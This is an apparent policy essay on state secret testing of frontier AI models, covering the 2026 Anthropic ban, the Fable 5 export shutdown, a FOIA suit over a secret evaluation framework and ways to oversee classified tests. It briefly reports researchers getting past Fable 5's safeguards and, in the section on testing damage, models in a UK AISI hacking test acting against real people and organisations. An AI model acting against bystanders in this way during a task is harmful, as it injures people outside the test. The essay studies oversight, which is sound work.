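Only governments buy tests that depend on state secrets, and in the United States a single agency may control all the work in a subject. An evaluator that depended on NNSA contracts might hesitate to criticise its funder, as an FFRDC might. The agency might also be unable to replace an evaluator that did bad work. This already happens with the laboratories. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 23 No. 09* reports that about half of the Energy Department's 2015 spending on operating contracts went to contracts that were awarded without competition or drew only one offer. The nuclear industry received only two bids for its attack team.

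More customers would not necessarily help. The private security laboratories had many, but they were the manufacturers whose products the laboratories tested. The mock attackers who tested the plants' security worked for the plants' lobby group. An agency could instead collect a fee from developers and assign evaluators itself, so that neither the developer nor the office that wrote the test chose who ran it. The evaluator could also keep its open commercial work, so that losing a government contract wouldn't ruin it. But then the same staff would be working for developers and grading their models in secret, and someone would have to watch for a conflict of interest like Wackenhut's.

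### More people who know

Every extra firm increases the risk of leaks by adding people with access, and contractors have leaked before. Edward Snowden, who took a large number of NSA documents in 2013, worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. Government employees have also betrayed secrets, so a ban on private testers wouldn't eliminate the risk.

Small lapses may be more common than deliberate leaks. The NRC's inspector general found that officials had sent the nuclear industry's lobby group a six-month schedule of mock attacks, which the group did not need and passed on to Wackenhut. GAO observed one exercise in which a lapse in protecting the attack plan may have helped the guards perform better. A test of an AI model could fail in the same way if the questions reached the developer before the model answered them.

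A second firm also means another group that could lose control of a model without safeguards.

Both risks are much smaller if the firm's staff travel to a government site, use its computers and leave everything there. The NNSA could let a few outsiders repeat part of its nuclear testing on those terms without sending any documents to a private office.

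## Whether the state is a steady and accountable tester

The case for leaving tests with the state depends on agencies continuing to run them and on somebody being able to check how well they do it. An agency seldom disappears, while a private evaluator can lose its clearance or run out of money. But a president can change an agency's instructions overnight.

### The ban on Anthropic's technology

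On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease" working with Anthropic's technology, though he gave them six months to phase it out. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) describes the dispute behind the order. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it to fire weapons without human involvement or for mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and announced that the military's contractors, suppliers and partners could no longer do business with it.

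This put the nuclear work in doubt, though it did not concern whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem's publication that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology".

The NNSA can't put secret questions to Claude without a copy on approved machines, and that copy came from Anthropic with Amazon's help. The tests would therefore have depended on both companies even if an official had argued for continuing them because testing a model for danger is different from using it. Amazon also sells to the military, so Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have made it choose between the military and Anthropic, both large customers. The government can't have enforced the ban that strictly, since Amazon was still supplying Anthropic with computing power in June.

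Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have announced how the review ended, so it is unclear whether the nuclear testing continued. Some other government work with the company did continue. The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, was still using Anthropic's Mythos models in June, within the six months allowed, and CAISI tested the company's safeguards that summer.

If the nuclear tests did stop, the gap is serious, because Anthropic was relying on the NNSA and ran none of its own. Other people can still use Claude after an agency stops buying it, so the danger the NNSA was measuring would remain, with no cleared expert known to be measuring it. A developer that depends on a single state tester can lose its testing over an unrelated dispute.

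### The June shutdown

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the Commerce Department letter barring foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

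The department did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it most likely used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials immediately require one company to get an export licence, without consulting the public. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Under the same rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it, which would explain why the ban covered Anthropic's foreign staff.

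Rozenshtein finds this basis plausible but incomplete. A model's weights are a kind of technology and fit the rules fairly well, but ordinary users never receive them. It is much less clear that a foreigner who types a question into a model on an American server has received an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, presumably because its members thought existing law was insufficient.

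The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and the company's chief executive raised it with the White House. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow, that it had turned up a few minor flaws the government already knew about, and that other public models could find them too.

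The Wall Street Journal's Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS NewsHour segment by Sy and Hudgins that some cybersecurity experts who had seen Amazon's report sided with Anthropic. But the public couldn't read the report, and there was no published standard for how serious a flaw had to be before the government would act. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

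The ban also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that the agency told some of its analysts they would lose the model. An American official told The Economist that the agency's red teams lost it too, because they had been using it through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for about 150 organisations. The red teams may have kept some earlier versions under other arrangements.

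In a national-security directive a week before the ban, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could cut off an AI system that American personnel depend on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that the government then made Anthropic cut off allied governments. The NSA's experience shows that one American agency could also cut off another's access.

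Commerce eased the controls in stages, first allowing Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. When it lifted the controls after 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The word "approve" is odd because the government had just signed an order disclaiming any power to license models.

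Anthropic added a new filter, which flags more harmless coding requests than the old one. The company also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI and the export-control office both belong to the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's account is right, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another had found inadequate a few weeks earlier. They could both be correct, since strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but such conflicting assessments make the department's decision hard for a developer to predict.

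The government deserves some credit. A well-placed company had warned it about a possible danger, its new testing process wasn't ready, and it reversed the ban within three weeks. A private evaluator in the same position could only have published a warning. But the government had no standard fixed beforehand to ensure that the same finding would lead to the same result for any developer. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the reversal but wrote on LinkedIn that the administration's record showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", CyberScoop reported.

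### Money, leaders and instructions

CAISI has changed its name and leadership since 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of president. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024, while the British government had launched the forerunner of UK AISI in 2023 with £100 million. These figures are old, and the British sum was meant to last more than a year, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, Liu estimated that the first year of classified hacking tests alone would cost three to seven times what Congress allowed CAISI in 2024.

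Britain changed its institute too, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in the name in February 2025. But UK AISI has kept publishing, even about an embarrassing failure of its own.

U.S. officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its findings, which prompted the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). The administration doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed or withdrawn the instruction, so it is unclear whether it still stands.

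When a state tester stops publishing, developers decide which of its findings the public hears about. Anthropic, for example, shared CAISI's verdict on its safeguards in a single flattering sentence. CAISI may have attached conditions or criticisms, but readers have no report to check.

Even a popular programme can depend on a temporary law. GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats. According to Protect Democracy's filing, the act lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A senior official admitted that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without it. In early September, Congress was debating an extension of about two months.

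### The lawsuit over the framework

Executive Order 14409 classifies the hacking benchmark but not the voluntary framework. In August the White House treated the framework as unclassified but did not publish it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. An unnamed official said that just because things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them ...".

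Critics of the framework came from both parties. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left and right wanted the text published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the most important technology in the world could not have "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported the day after the preview that lawmakers had attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy.

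Protect Democracy had requested the text from four offices on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives anyone a right to government records unless an exemption applies. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The group sued on September 1 and asked the court to order a quick answer while the rules could still inform debates in Congress and California's legislature.

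The first records arrived within two weeks, but nearly all of the 132 pages were redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they showed little except that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15 the two sides narrowed the request to four things: the framework itself, the terms that companies accept when they join GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. The government answered on October 30. It had found 30 records, and it withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the government's list:

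| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security; the 2015 information-sharing act; internal and presidential advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | Internal, presidential and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security; the 2015 act; confidential business information |

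The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite the September agreement. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

In the list, officials described the 28 messages as naming partners cleared for early access to "a covered model", so they seem to have treated at least one model as covered. But the messages begin five weeks before the framework existed, and officials may have used the term loosely. The government also named the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both schemes. Relying on a draft order is less of a problem while the scheme is truly voluntary, because officials don't need a statute to ask a company for a favour.

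### The government's reasons

The government's best argument is for withholding the names of the trusted partners. Officials identified them from customer lists that developers had supplied in confidence. Publishing the names would reveal those customers to a developer's rivals, and developers might then stop sharing such lists. It would also show foreign spies which organisations held the strongest hacking models before anyone else, and some of these, such as a regional power company, might be easier to steal from than OpenAI.

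Parts of the framework may need protection for similar reasons. On the day of the preview, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the framework was expected to include rules on cybersecurity and insider risk. A detailed account of how the government guards an unreleased model would help someone trying to steal that model. The executive order does not require officials to publish any of the framework.

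The advice exemption also has a sound purpose, since a president's lawyers will be franker about a draft order if they don't expect their comments to be published. This is a good reason to withhold the May draft. It is a weaker reason to withhold the finished framework, because courts don't usually let an agency withhold a rule it applies by calling it deliberation, although the privilege for presidential communications is broader.

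The national-security ground is harder to follow. It covers only information that officials have properly classified, and in August the White House treated the framework as unclassified. The official quoted then may have been wrong. If so, officials showed a classified document to company staff, who would have needed clearances to read it. Alternatively, someone may have classified the framework afterwards, which Executive Order 13526 permits even after a request arrives, if a senior official takes responsibility for each document. The government has not publicly offered either explanation.

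FOIA also requires an agency to release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts. The government maintained that it could separate nothing in the 60 pages. That seems doubtful, because the press had already reported the framework's main provisions. An attacker would learn very little from the definition of a covered model, the office to contact or the steps of the review, and companies outside the August meetings need this information to take part.

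### Customers as judges

One reason outsiders might want to see the rules is that the Defense Department both tests AI models and buys from the companies that make them. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each for AI tools. The NSA, which is part of the department, evaluates such models and also uses some of them.

Such interests can push a verdict either way. An agency that relies on a model might prefer not to find a fault that would take it off the market, while one that is angry with the developer might be too ready to find fault. The NSA's red teams saw in June how quickly a model can be withdrawn. Hegseth celebrated the June ban as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". His remark doesn't show that anger caused the ban, since Amazon gave the warning and another department gave the order. But Amazon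 also had conflicting interests, because it invested in Anthropic, supplied it and made rival models.

Shortly after Trump cut Anthropic off, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that his company would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. A department that has just lost one supplier has an extra reason to test its replacement leniently. The PBS segment also raised the possibility that the government could become an Anthropic shareholder, in which case it would profit directly from favourable verdicts on the company's models.

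The weapons laboratories have a milder version of the problem. Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer, and its scientists have studied the company's models for biological risk. A scientist whose project depends on a developer's goodwill, and who may also have friends there, has an incentive not to write a damaging report on its next model. The partnership also helps testing, because people who use a model every day learn where it fails. Nobody has published evidence that a laboratory softened a finding, but when findings are secret, the public wouldn't see such evidence even if it existed.

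A government can reduce these conflicts by keeping the people who test a model separate from those who buy it, and by requiring testers to disclose any joint projects with its developer. CAISI comes closer to this than the NSA does, because it has no hackers or soldiers who would use the models it tests.

### When the test itself does damage

State testing can also endanger bystanders. In July 2026, the two models in UK AISI's hacking test acted against real people and organisations. The private firm Irregular had a similar accident, so this doesn't show that governments are especially careless. But governments tend to ask for models with fewer safeguards, which makes their accidents more dangerous.

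UK AISI published what happened, including what it still didn't understand. If the test had been classified, the people whose project the models attacked might never have learned who was responsible, and other testers could have repeated the mistake.

### What an outsider learns from a secret pass

Suppose the NSA announces that a model has passed its classified benchmark, without describing the test. How much safer should that make anyone feel?

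The chance that a model is dangerous after passing the test depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, each has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test. If the test also wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 900 harmless models, the other 810 will pass.

| Share of dangerous models caught | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is dangerous |
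| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |
| 30% | 70 | 810 | 8.0% |

A pass on the good test lowers the estimated danger from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, while a pass on the poor test barely changes it. The announcement would be the same in both cases, so an outsider who thought the two tests equally likely should put the danger at about 5 per cent. An official who knew that the test was good could be much more confident that the danger was low.

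The public's position is worse, because it often can't tell whether a model was tested. Suppose officials use the good test, but developers submit only half their models, chosen at random, and release the rest untested. If the government announces nothing, an outsider sees only a released model with no warning attached. Of 910 such models, 55 would be dangerous, or about 6 per cent. The figure would be higher if developers withheld from testing the models that worried them most. Everyone except the officials who knew which models had been tested would lose most of the benefit of an excellent test. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, the public knows that the government reviewed the model but not whether the NSA ran the benchmark on it.

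Testers could publish the benchmark's catch rate without telling an attacker anything useful. To measure it, they could run the benchmark on models that open tests have already shown to be dangerous and count how many it flags. If it flagged 18 out of 20, the true rate would probably lie between 68 and 99 per cent. Even at 68 per cent, a model that passed would have less than a 4 per cent chance of being dangerous, half the chance with the poor test. The public would still need some reason to believe the published number.

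### Who can check behind the secrecy

Four kinds of people can look at secret work on the public's behalf: members of Congress, inspectors general, auditors from the GAO, and judges.

The intelligence committees of Congress are the obvious overseers of the NSA's testing. Intelligence agencies must by law keep the committees informed of their activities. Committee members can receive secrets without a clearance, though their staff need one. The committees can also call officials in, compare one year's account with the next, and cut budgets.

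In June, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate's committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. According to Defense One, The Economist's defence editor then posted that an American official thought Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise to test internal networks. This arrangement let a member of the opposition learn of a secret test. But he couldn't publish the evidence, and the correction came from an unnamed official through a journalist's post, so readers couldn't tell which account was right.

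Inspectors general work inside departments and agencies and can read classified files. They are well suited to answering questions that a committee would struggle with, such as whether the NSA applied the same threshold to two rival developers or whether an employee with a stake in one of them took part in the testing. The earlier disputes over mock attacks on nuclear plants show that such checks can work. The nuclear regulator's inspector general and the GAO both examined protected material and published useful criticism without revealing how to attack a plant.

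These checks require independence, which a president can weaken. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's. GAO is better protected because it answers to Congress, but it would need the NSA's cooperation and staff who have security clearances and understand AI.

If someone sues under FOIA, a judge may read the withheld records in private and order the government to release anything it has no right to withhold. A judge could read a seven-page framework in an afternoon. But courts tend to defer to officials on what would harm national security, and they can rule only on whether to release a record, not on whether a benchmark is any good.

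FOIA is also slow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports a record backlog in the 2025 fiscal year and an average wait of 171 days for a simple request to the Education Department. Protect Democracy, which sued to speed up its request, waited 84 days for a refusal, and developers released several frontier models in that time.

A declassified summary would reach the public sooner. American intelligence chiefs already publish yearly counts of the people they have under surveillance, without naming them. A similar summary of AI tests could show how many models officials tested, how many they labelled, how long each review took and what share of known dangerous models the benchmark caught. Officials would write it themselves, so an inspector general or a cleared GAO team should check the figures against the secret files before publication.
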